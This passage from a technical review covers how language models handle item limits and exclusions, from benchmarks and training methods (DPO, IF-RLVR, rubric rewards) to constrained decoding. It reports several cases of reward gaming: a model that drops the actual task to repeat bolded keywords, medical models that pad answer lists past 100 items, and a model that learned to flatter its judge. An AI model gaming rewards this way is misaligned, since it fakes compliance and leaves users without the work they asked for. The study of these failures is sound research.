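With p = 0.2 and five attempts, the formula gives 67%, a gain of 47 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points, where the formula predicted 51 to 54. The five answers to a request nearly always differed in wording, but when one failed, the others often did too. More attempts can't raise the success rate on requests that a model always fails or always satisfies.

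Self-correction and retries each moved the 50% threshold by at most one or two constraints. Retries also require a verifier to identify which of the five answers complies.

### Hundreds of keywords

Models handled more than a hundred constraints in the IFScale benchmark, which seems hard to reconcile with a limit of a few. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given keywords. When given 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while Llama 4 Scout fell quickly and levelled off at a low rate.

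Keywords are much easier to combine than the constraints in Vasileva's pool, because each one can go anywhere in the report and nothing the model writes later can undo its inclusion. The figures also measure compliance with each keyword rather than with the whole list. If failures were independent, a model that included each of 150 keywords 99% of the time would include all of them in only 22% of its reports, and one that included each of 500 keywords 68% of the time would almost never include them all.

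A keyword's position mattered most in lists of intermediate length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared errors on the last third of the list of required keywords with errors on the first third. The two were similar for short lists, but at around 150 to 200 keywords, models missed the later ones noticeably more often. Beyond 300, the difference shrank as models began to miss keywords throughout the list. When models missed a keyword, they usually left it out altogether instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". None of the constraints was an exclusion or an item limit, so the results don't show how many exclusions or item limits a model can handle.

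### Order and conflict in business writing

MOSAIC, a benchmark from the bank Capital One, is closer to ordinary business use. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and internal memos. Each prompt had between 1 and 20 constraints, drawn from a pool of 21, on matters such as tone, format and sentence length. One constraint was to avoid given keywords. Averaged across all numbers of constraints, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with it more than 99% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 81% and Mixtral 75%.

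Nearly all the models did worse once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Between 7 and 15 there was no steady trend, perhaps because the particular combination of constraints mattered more than the number. The scoring was lenient, since a constraint counted as met if the answer earned at least half of its partial score, so the decline is hard to compare with the one Vasileva measured.

The effect of position depended on the model. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. In Vasileva's data, position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance. Both findings can be true, because opposite effects in different models could cancel out when their results are combined.

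The order of hard and easy constraints may also matter. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that models performed better when the prompt listed hard constraints before easy ones, and that they followed a type of constraint better when they attended to it more. Vasileva's shuffled lists were not designed to compare such orderings.

Some pairs of constraints in MOSAIC did conflict. Models that had to include given keywords were less likely to reach a target level of readability, with correlations of −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Qwen3 had trouble combining JSON output with a required marker at the start of the content (−0.53). Both conflicts come at least partly from the request, because long keywords make a text harder to read and a marker in front of the JSON makes it invalid.

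### Interference or accumulation?

Two explanations have been offered for the fall in joint compliance. Under accumulation, each constraint is as hard as before, but more constraints mean more chances to fail. Under interference, adding constraints makes each one harder. Vasileva favours accumulation because the correlations between failures are weak and almost never negative. But those correlations compare answers with the same number of constraints, so they can't show whether adding constraints makes them all harder to the same degree. The fall in per-constraint compliance from 72% to 41% is evidence that it does, although refusals and the token allowance account for some of the fall.

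In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) provide a way to separate the two effects. They gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible constraints from IFEval, then tried to predict joint compliance by multiplying the compliance rates for individual constraints. With rates measured for each constraint alone, the predictions for ten constraints were off by 34 percentage points on average. With rates measured for each constraint alongside nine others, the error was only 2 points. Multiplying rates therefore predicts joint compliance well, as accumulation implies, but only when the rates already include the drop caused by the other constraints.

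GPT-4o met a single constraint 94% of the time. Even if that rate had held for each of ten constraints, it would have met all ten only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). But its per-constraint rate fell to 85%, and it met all ten 21% of the time. Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether answers met all ten constraints. It passed 66% of them, about three times as many as the checking programs did, so relying on a model judge could have hidden much of the fall.

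Compliance with some constraints falls far more than the average. In a separate test on Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. The other rules included adding a licence notice and explanatory text to the code, and long sentences in these additions could have exceeded the limit.

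Such cases illustrate Kutomanov's objection to this whole line of research. Constraints on the same text restrict one another even when they are compatible, so adding constraints makes the task itself harder. A lower score then doesn't show whether the model is overloaded or the task is harder.

Kutomanov's own experiment avoids this by using rules that can't affect one another. GPT-4o mini received meaningless strings of words and a list of replacements, such as "stone" for "lake". Each rule applied to a different word, and no replacement triggered another rule. Across 642,430 replacements, accuracy still declined as the number of rules grew. The model could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, or about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. This is good evidence that adding rules lowers accuracy even when the rules don't interact, although GPT-4o mini is a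 small model from 2024 and its capacity is a poor guide to that of current models.

Attention may be part of the cause. According to *Attend to the Active*, parts of an instruction that don't currently apply can still draw the model's attention and disrupt its output. Vasileva reports that steering attention away from them during generation recovered between 6 and 10 points. But that work concerns sub-tasks that are active one at a time, whereas an item limit or an exclusion applies throughout the answer.

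If both explanations are right, removing constraints leaves fewer to break and makes the remaining ones easier to follow. In the tests by Harada and colleagues, joint compliance was 21% with ten constraints and 57% with five. If each constraint had stayed equally hard, halving the number would have raised joint compliance only to about 46%, the square root of 21%. The rest of the gain came from the five remaining constraints becoming easier to follow.

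## How are models trained to respect limits and exclusions?

Developers can train a model to meet more of the constraints in a request. The simplest method is to train it on compliant answers. Preference training pairs a compliant answer with one that breaks a constraint. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that meet the constraints.

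### Imitating compliant answers

Instruction tuning needs requests with constraints and sample answers that obey them. For each example, training reduces the quantity

−[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ],

which makes every token of the sample answer more likely. To teach a limit of five restaurants, a developer would collect requests for five and answers that name five.

This signal is poorly suited to teaching limits and exclusions. The formula weights all tokens equally, so the marker that ends the list after the fifth restaurant counts as only one token among perhaps a hundred. An exclusion leaves no visible trace in the sample, since an answer without Luigi's could also answer a request that never mentioned it.

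Training a model to imitate another model's answers can make it worse at meeting a requested length. In the LARFT study, Zhang and colleagues trained four small models on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 8,732 requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words. Llama 3.1 8B's average error on short texts rose from 12.7 to 54.4 words. The other three models also got worse on short texts, but all four improved on long ones. The researchers suspect that long answers dominated the training, which is plausible because a 2,000-word answer has about a hundred times as many tokens as a 20-word one. They also point out that the models never saw an answer of the wrong length marked as wrong.

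### Pairs that differ in compliance

Preference pairs supply those negative examples. The studies below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it reduces

−log σ( β · [ log P(y₊ | x)/P_ref(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)/P_ref(y₋ | x) ] ),

where P is the model in training and P_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

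Ordinary preference pairs tend to favour longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adapts such pairs to train models to follow word limits. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. The researchers add a 210-word limit to the prompt, which both answers meet, and keep the preference. They then make a second pair with a limit drawn at random between 120 and 200 words, say 150. The longer answer now breaks the limit, so the shorter one becomes preferred. Because the preference between the same two answers depends on the limit, a general bias towards long or short answers no longer helps the model.

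With ordinary DPO, Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit in 65.8% of its answers to a set of general requests. Adding the new pairs reduced that to 7.1%, while a version of DPO that penalises length in general reduced it only to 45.0%. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them, and the model trained on the new pairs still exceeded fewer than 10%.

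Its win rate against a strong baseline also rose, from 4.6% to 13.6%, but every answer over the limit counted as a loss. Among answers that kept to the limit, it rose only from about 13.5% to 14.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from keeping to the limit more often. The same method should work for item limits, with a list of seven ideas losing to a list of five when the prompt allows at most five. The study tested only maximum word counts, always phrased the same way.

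The best-known early work on exclusions is *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024). They call the banned topic the Pink Elephant and the desired alternative the Grey Elephant. In their example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not bring up American ones.

GPT-4 first proposed everyday topics, which the researchers filtered by hand, and then listed about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations that began with the permitted topic in a pair and drifted towards the banned one, which the chatbot mentioned in its last reply. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the banned topic. The researchers had to hide the plan during this step because the model tended to leave the banned topic in when the plan was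 visible.

The rewritten reply became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. This step, called Direct Principle Feedback, saves the work of ranking answers. Because each revision starts from the original reply, the two should differ mainly in whether they mention the topic. The researchers removed conversations in which the topic was mentioned too early or was still mentioned after the revision, which left about 162,000.

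They trained two OpenHermes models, which are versions of Llama 2, and tested them on pairs of topics that the training data did not contain. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the banned topic, directly or indirectly:

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
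| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before this training, the 7B model mentioned the topic slightly more often when told to avoid it. This is weak evidence of priming, because the difference is three points with a reported uncertainty of 1.3, the 13B model showed no change, and the other two models mentioned the topic less. Castricato and colleagues also saw models without this training answer the question and then apologise, saying that they were not allowed to discuss the topic. A judge checking for any mention would probably count an apology that names the topic, even if the rest of the reply complied.

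The training roughly halved mentions of banned topics. The mention rate without a ban stayed at 34%, so the models had learned to obey the instruction rather than avoid those topics in general. The researchers left bans on whole categories and on several things at once to future work.

### Rewarding answers that pass a program

DPO trains a model on existing texts, often written by other models, whereas RLVR trains it on its own answers, including its mistakes. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to verifiable constraints under the name IF-RLVR.

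The researchers took requests from the public data behind Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, and added up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, and a list of known conflicts was used to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The prompts didn't need sample answers, because the training signal came from programs that check the model's responses. One of the new templates bans a keyword taken from the request itself, so the model practises leaving out words that the subject would normally require.

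The reward for an answer to a prompt with n constraints is

R = v₁·m₁·w₁ + v₂·m₂·w₂ + … + vₙ·mₙ·wₙ,

where vᵢ is the program's verdict on constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ set how much it counts. If v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the other factors are all 1, R is simply the number of constraints met.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, 16 in this study, and compares their rewards:

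A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four answers to a request with three constraints receive rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the answers' advantages (A) are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last less likely. If all the answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

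IF-RLVR raised the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, already trained with DPO, from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On IFEval, compliance with keyword constraints, which include bans, rose from 79.3% to 95.4%, and compliance with length constraints rose from 68.6% to 89.3%.

To compare the algorithms, Pyatkin and colleagues also ran DPO and GRPO on the same prompts. For DPO, they collected answers from five models and paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one. This gave usable pairs for 31,751 prompts.

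| Starting model | Test | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, also DPO-trained | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, also DPO-trained | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in every comparison, but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench. DPO did worse partly because good pairs of responses were hard to find. The five models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts, and of the prompts they got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO can still learn from a prompt when no attempt meets every constraint, as long as some attempts meet more than others.

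Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better than those trained on prompts with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. Models that had practised "at most N sentences" only with N between 20 and 40 did worse on limits below 20. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better. By analogy, a developer who wants a model to respect limits of 3 to 20 items should not train it only on lists of five.

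Skills did not transfer freely between categories. Leaving either length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores the most, whereas leaving out constraints on capital letters or formatting barely mattered. For conversations, training on a mix of single requests and requests to rewrite an earlier answer worked best. With this mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8 on IFBench's single requests and 72.9 on its rewrites, compared with 45.9 and 71.7 after training on single requests alone.

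### When the constraint displaces the task

Programs that check only the constraint can distort training as well as test scores. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt included a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. The trained model ignored the pricing problem and repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold.

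Most failures were milder, but they lowered the model's general scores. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by only one to two points. The quality of open-ended answers suffered most, and the reward had not measured it.

The researchers' remedy adds a general reward model. Let V be the reward from the programs and S the reward model's score. The final reward F is

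- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7;
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7;
- V, if V is not above 0.

The threshold of 7 was close to the reward model's average score. With a single constraint worth 1, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. With several constraints, quality can outweigh compliance. For example, a good answer that meets one of two constraints earns 2, but a poor answer that meets both earns 1.5.

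| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with program rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward restored most of the lost quality but erased much of the gain in compliance, leaving only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. This result comes from one threshold setting after 1,100 training steps, so a better balance may exist. A reward model can also bring back the preference for length that pushes lists past their limits, though the study did not test this.

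### Exclusions without an instruction

Sometimes a developer wants a permanent exclusion that needs no instruction in the prompt, as OpenAI did with goblins. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version was trained to imitate 900 recipes in which a script had replaced the five ingredients. The other was trained with GRPO, where the reward was the share of the five ingredients left out. Recipes that were too short scored zero, so the model couldn't earn a reward by writing nothing.

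When asked what it would cook with, the untrained model avoided all five ingredients for 4% of dishes. The trained versions did so for about 90%. But they also named the ingredients less often when asked what a professional chef would use. The untrained model included at least one in 93% of its answers, compared with 36% after imitation and 14% after GRPO. Both trained versions also became worse at listing what they avoided.

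The rewards explain the difference. GRPO penalised "butter" wherever it appeared in the training recipes and rewarded nothing else, while the imitated recipes still contained ordinary cooking knowledge. Agarwal then rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef. The two rewards conflicted, and the model came to use the banned ingredients almost everywhere.

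This experiment used one small model, five ingredients and 100 test dishes. Still, it suggests that if a shop trains its chatbot never to recommend a competitor, the chatbot might also stop recognising the competitor in a customer's question. The Pink Elephant models avoided this problem, probably because their prompts stated the ban, which let them distinguish the two situations.

### Rewards for constraints on meaning

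Training on exclusions such as "no seafood" needs a model to judge the responses. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else.

A preliminary test supports this division. Given two answers to a request, each method had to pick the one that followed the request better. When the worse answer broke only constraints on form, programs were right 60.6% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, 31.5%. When it broke only constraints on style or content, programs were right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Ties presumably counted as failures, which would explain the figures below 50%. The judge was especially poor at checking length and keywords, so a program should check a ban on a single word even when a judge is available.

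To obtain realistic requests, Peng and colleagues had a language model describe constraints that an existing answer satisfied, then added them to the original instruction. This method rarely produces impossible combinations, because at least one text is known to meet all the constraints. The resulting 22,000 instructions average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge.

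The programs score the answer 1 if it meets all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise. The judge scores the remaining constraints the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An answer with exactly five restaurants, one of them a seafood place, would earn 0.5 because it meets the limit but breaks the exclusion.

Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of an instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model from 68.4 to 84.5. This score counts a response as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. Without the judge, the model scored only 74.7 on IFEval, and 59 instead of 72 on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints. Using the judge for everything lowered the scores less, to 81.7 and 70.

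General ability did not decline, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. This doesn't prove that a judge prevents the damage seen with IF-RLVR, because this model had not yet been through preference training, so its score had less room to fall. Its final score was also about the same as the IF-RLVR model's 21.3.

Judging is also slow. With QwQ-32B on eight graphics processors, scoring one batch took about 180 seconds, or 80% of each training step. A judge with seven billion parameters, trained on QwQ's judgments, took 120 seconds on one processor, and the model trained with this judge scored 80.0 on IFEval.

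The way verdicts on individual constraints combine into one reward also affects what a model learns. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two options, an all-or-nothing reward and the share of constraints met. If a model meets each of 20 constraints 80% of the time, and failures are independent, about 1% of its answers meet them all. A group of 16 answers would then contain no full success 83% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from that group under an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding the share of constraints met gives the model something to learn from nearly every time, but an answer that breaks the user's only exclusion and meets the other 19 constraints still earns 0.95.

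*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) computes a value for every constraint at each token, adds up the values for that token and limits the total to between −5 and 5. It then adds twice this total to the token's reward for matching a teacher model. Token-level feedback could be valuable for exclusions, where a single word may be the only fault in an otherwise good answer.

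Rubrics allow training on longer lists of requirements. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write 1,000 professional requests, such as schedules and business letters, with 10 to 40 yes-or-no criteria each. Their general formula is

r = (share of required criteria met) + α · (share of bonus criteria met) − β · (share of penalty criteria broken).

The penalty term can give an exclusion more weight. Breaking an exclusion lowers the score by 0.05 if it is one of 20 required criteria, but by a full point if it is the only penalty criterion and β is 1. Mehta and colleagues made all the criteria required in the instruction-following experiment, so they did not test this.

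The researchers put much of their effort into making the judge reliable. The person who wrote each criterion graded a sample answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion told a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge wrongly marked "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds before the judge got it right. A vague exclusion can therefore do harm in training, because the model learns to follow the judge's interpretation of it.

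After training on about 900 of the requests, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on unseen ones, up from 57.9%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, without this training, met 73.9%. On AdvancedIF, the smaller model's joint compliance rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, with the largest gain on constraints in system prompts. Its score on a test of whether a model keeps following an instruction from earlier in a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training request was a single message. This improvement would help with exclusions that a user states only once.

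All these figures come from one training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made training data. They read sample answers and found no sign that the model had learned to flatter the judge, which the model trained by He and colleagues had learned to do.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 402 AdvancedIF prompts. Training on rubric scores raised the number of validation answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average answer became a third shorter. So training on rubrics does not have to make answers longer, even though criteria that require content often favour longer answers.

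### Rewards for length and the number of items

For an exact word count, a program can give partial credit. In LARFT, the reward for an answer of L words when the user asked for c is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c).

When the target is 100 words, answers of 90 and 110 words both score 0.9. This formula suits an exact target, but a user who asked for at most 100 words would accept only the shorter answer, so a maximum needs a different formula.

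LARFT also has the model practise counting throughout the reinforcement learning. If the model writes 150 words when asked for 100, the answer earns a low reward, but it is still a correct example of a 150-word text. The model sees it again with the question of how many words it contains, and learns to answer "150". These are the results for two of the four models:

| Model and training | LIFEBench | IFEval |
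|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length reward only | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LARFT | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 53.8 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, length reward only | 70.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LARFT | 80.6 | 81.5 |

Training with the length reward alone lowered Llama's IFEval score by more than 12 points, so training on one constraint can make a model worse at following others. Adding the counting task recovered most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether mixing other constraints into the training would have done the same.

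Length control may also fail to carry over to new instructions. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) reports that, before any training on the task, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote too many words in 744 of 800 descriptions when tested on word ranges different from those used in training. After imitation and DPO on the original ranges, it still often exceeded the new ones. The 426 preference pairs included 71 rejected answers that were too short and 71 that were too long, and the preferred answers were on average only 0.056 words longer than the rejected ones. This balance avoids teaching a preference for length, but the training evidently did not teach the model to follow a new range in the prompt.

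Fewer studies address the number of items, and the clearest case is a failure. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a list of candidates, and rewarded lists that contained the correct answer. Some models began to write lists of more than 100 items, since an extra guess could raise the reward but never lower it.

The proposed fix multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of items. For example, a hypothetical factor of 5/n for lists of n > 5 items would give a correct list of five its full reward but cut the reward for a correct list of 100 to 0.05. A fixed penalty like this teaches the model to write shorter lists in general. To teach the model to follow whatever number a user names, the program that computes the reward has to compare the item count with the number in the prompt, as IFEval's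 check for exactly N bullet points does. IF-RLVR training included that constraint among many others, and compliance in its category rose from 94.2% to 99.2%.

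## What can decoding rules and output checks guarantee?

Training makes a compliant answer more likely, but the model may still list a sixth restaurant or mention Luigi's. Software around the model can guarantee compliance by blocking tokens as the model writes, or by inspecting the finished answer and withholding it if it breaks the instruction. Both methods work only for constraints that a program can check.

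### Banning tokens

A token mask is a decoding rule that sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. The remaining probabilities must then add up to 1 again, so the software divides each of them by their sum. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token v is

P′(v) = P(v) / (sum of P(w) over all w in A) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and a developer has masked the token "Paris". With invented probabilities, the choice of the first token changes like this:

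| First token | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "PAR" | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Lyon" | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.20, so each becomes five times as likely. But "The" probably leads to "The capital of France is Paris", and the mask doesn't block "Paris" there because models encode a word differently after a space, as *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) notes. The mask also allows "PAR" followed by "IS", and it allows "Lyon", which is the wrong answer.

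*ChopChop* (2025) calls constrained decoding sound if every text it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can still produce every text that does. The mask on "Paris" is not sound. A developer can add more spellings, but a broad ban soon stops being complete. In one of their Taboo experiments, Candussio and colleagues banned every token that was a prefix of a forbidden word's stem or started with that stem. For "Paris", such a rule would block "Parisian", as intended, but could also block "parish" and short tokens such as "Par", which many unrelated words need.

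Names that span several tokens cause the same difficulty. If a model writes "Luigi's" as "Lu", "igi" and "'s", masking "Lu" would also rule out "Lucia's", so the software should block "igi" only when it follows "Lu". *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* derived 871 suspect tokens from a list of offensive words, with and without a leading space. Some of these tokens are offensive only in combination with others.

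In a second method that Candussio and colleagues tried, the software waits until the model completes a word with a forbidden stem. It then returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue from there. Other words that use the token can still appear elsewhere in the text. *Antislop* (2025) uses similar backtracking against overused words and phrases, with an adjustable ban strength. In its example of a weak ban, the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005, so "Tapestry" stays. At a medium strength, the method suppressed the listed phrases in 90% of ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. The medium strength would suit a user who is tired of em dashes, but a company that has banned a competitor's name needs the full-strength version.

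None of these methods stops the model from writing "the French capital". Candussio and colleagues note that their ban forces the model to use synonyms and paraphrases, which is the aim in the game Taboo but a failure if the user wanted to avoid the subject. Paraphrasing can also take more words. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocked a model's first choice at the start of every word, and the model's answers to school mathematics problems became about 1.4 times as long. Banning one word restricts the model far less, so it should add much less length.

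### Counting items with a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding uses a formal description of valid output, called a grammar, to recompute the mask at every step. The mask blocks every token that would provably lead to an output outside the grammar (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025).

For an item limit, the grammar can be a finite-state automaton, which consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes how to run one: the software remembers the current state and follows the rule that matches the next piece of text. To limit a list to N items, the state can record how many items the model has finished. With one restaurant per line, the procedure is:

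1. The answer begins in state 0, with no finished items.
2. Each line break after an item moves the automaton from state k to state k + 1.
3. Below state N, the model may start another item.
4. In state N, the mask blocks everything except the token that ends the answer, which therefore gets a probability of 1.

For a limit of exactly N, the mask also blocks the end token until the list has N items. For a range, it allows the end token once the list reaches the lower bound.

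This limit holds even if the model loses count or has learned to prefer long answers. But the automaton counts line breaks, so "Marco's or Bella's" on one line counts as a single item. Enforcing a minimum can also force the model to pad the list, for example if the software blocks the end token until the fifth line but the village has only three suitable restaurants. Barali and Paudel saw models pad lists even when no software enforced the minimum.

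The software also needs the model's full set of token probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not provide them, so outside developers couldn't use the method with those models. The large providers now run constrained decoding themselves.

### What the providers' interfaces support

A developer who wants constrained output sends a JSON schema with the request. In the schema language, "maxItems" and "minItems" set the bounds of a list. The providers document their support in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, Google's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, and it differs:

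| Provider | Maximum number of items | Minimum number of items | Response to an unsupported rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Error |
| Google | Supported | Supported | Ignores the rule |
| Anthropic | Not supported | Only 0 or 1 | Error |

The company dottxt, which specialises in constrained decoding, also enforces both bounds, according to dottxt's *Bounded arrays*.

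With Anthropic's interface, a developer could get exactly five restaurants by defining an object with five required fields. Optional fields could express "at most five", but Anthropic warns that each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it allows at most 24 per request. Anthropic's programming libraries can also convert a schema with unsupported rules into one that the interface accepts, and its Python library then validates the response. The library checks a maximum handled this way only after the model has finished its answer, so the model can still exceed it.

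Exclusions are harder to express. OpenAI does not support the schema keyword "not". Anthropic does not support lookahead in text patterns, the usual way to write "any text that doesn't contain Luigi's". Google ignores unsupported rules, which is riskier because a developer could add a ban that has no effect and receive no error.

It is often easier to list what the model may name. To exclude Luigi's, a city guide with 300 restaurants could make the other 299 names the only permitted values of a field. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 such values in a schema. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports documented limits of about 200 for Anthropic and 120 for Gemini, and presents a method that prepares much longer lists in 30 to 67 milliseconds. The list restricts only its own field, so the model can still mention Luigi's if the schema also has a free-text field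 for comments.

Even supported rules have exceptions. Anthropic says that a refusal takes precedence over the schema and an answer cut off by the token limit may not match it. The model may also change the capitalization of a permitted value, so a program that compares these values should ignore case. Google advises developers to validate the final output because valid JSON can still contain incorrect values.

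### A recommender that can name only real films

A film recommender shows how a decoder can guarantee one property of a list but not others. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, trained Llama 3 8B to recommend films from a catalogue of 3,883 titles. In each test, the model was given ten films a user had liked and had to recommend ten more.

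The model writes a marker before and after each title. Between the markers, a mask allows only tokens that continue a title in the catalogue. The software finds these tokens with a prefix tree, in which titles that begin with the same tokens share a branch. The model can write the closing marker only after it completes a title. Outside the markers, it can write anything, including another title or the end of the answer. The decoder therefore guarantees that every title between the markers is in the catalogue, but it doesn't enforce the number of films or prevent repeats.

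| Version | Titles outside the catalogue | Lists of exactly ten | Repeated films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no mask | 2.08% | 0.06% | 3.12% | 7.47% |
| Same model, with mask | 0% | 0.02% | 4.86% | 7.43% |
| Catalogue-constrained training, with mask | 0% | 100% | 10.56% | 9.89% |
| The same, with varied prompts in training | 0% | 100% | 8.01% | 10.67% |

Adding the mask removed the invented titles, but nearly every list still had the wrong length. The hit rate, which is the share of users whose list included a film they had liked and the researchers had held back, hardly changed. Repeats became more common, perhaps because the model sometimes replaced an invented title with one it had already used.

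The third version was trained under conditions closer to decoding with the mask. Inside a title, training compared the correct token only with others that the catalogue allowed, so the model was not penalised for giving probability to tokens that the mask would remove anyway. Every list in the tests then had ten films, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Every test request was for ten films, so the results don't show what the model would do if a user asked for seven.

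The decoder could guarantee more with small changes. A counter would fix the number of items, and deleting each title from the tree after the model uses it would prevent repeats. Building the tree without the films the user excluded would keep them out of the output. Goksu and colleagues did not test these changes.

### How masks distort the choice

A mask acts on one token at a time, so it may block a banned name only after the model has started writing it. Suppose a model would recommend Luigi's 59% of the time, Lucca 1% and Marco's 40%, and that the first token of both Luigi's and Lucca is "Lu". If Luigi's is banned, the correct probabilities are 40/41, or about 98%, for Marco's and 2% for Lucca. But the mask has to allow "Lu", since Lucca is a valid answer. The model still writes "Lu" 60% of the time, can't continue with "igi", and recommends Lucca. The answer obeys the exclusion, but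 it is usually a restaurant the model would almost never have chosen.

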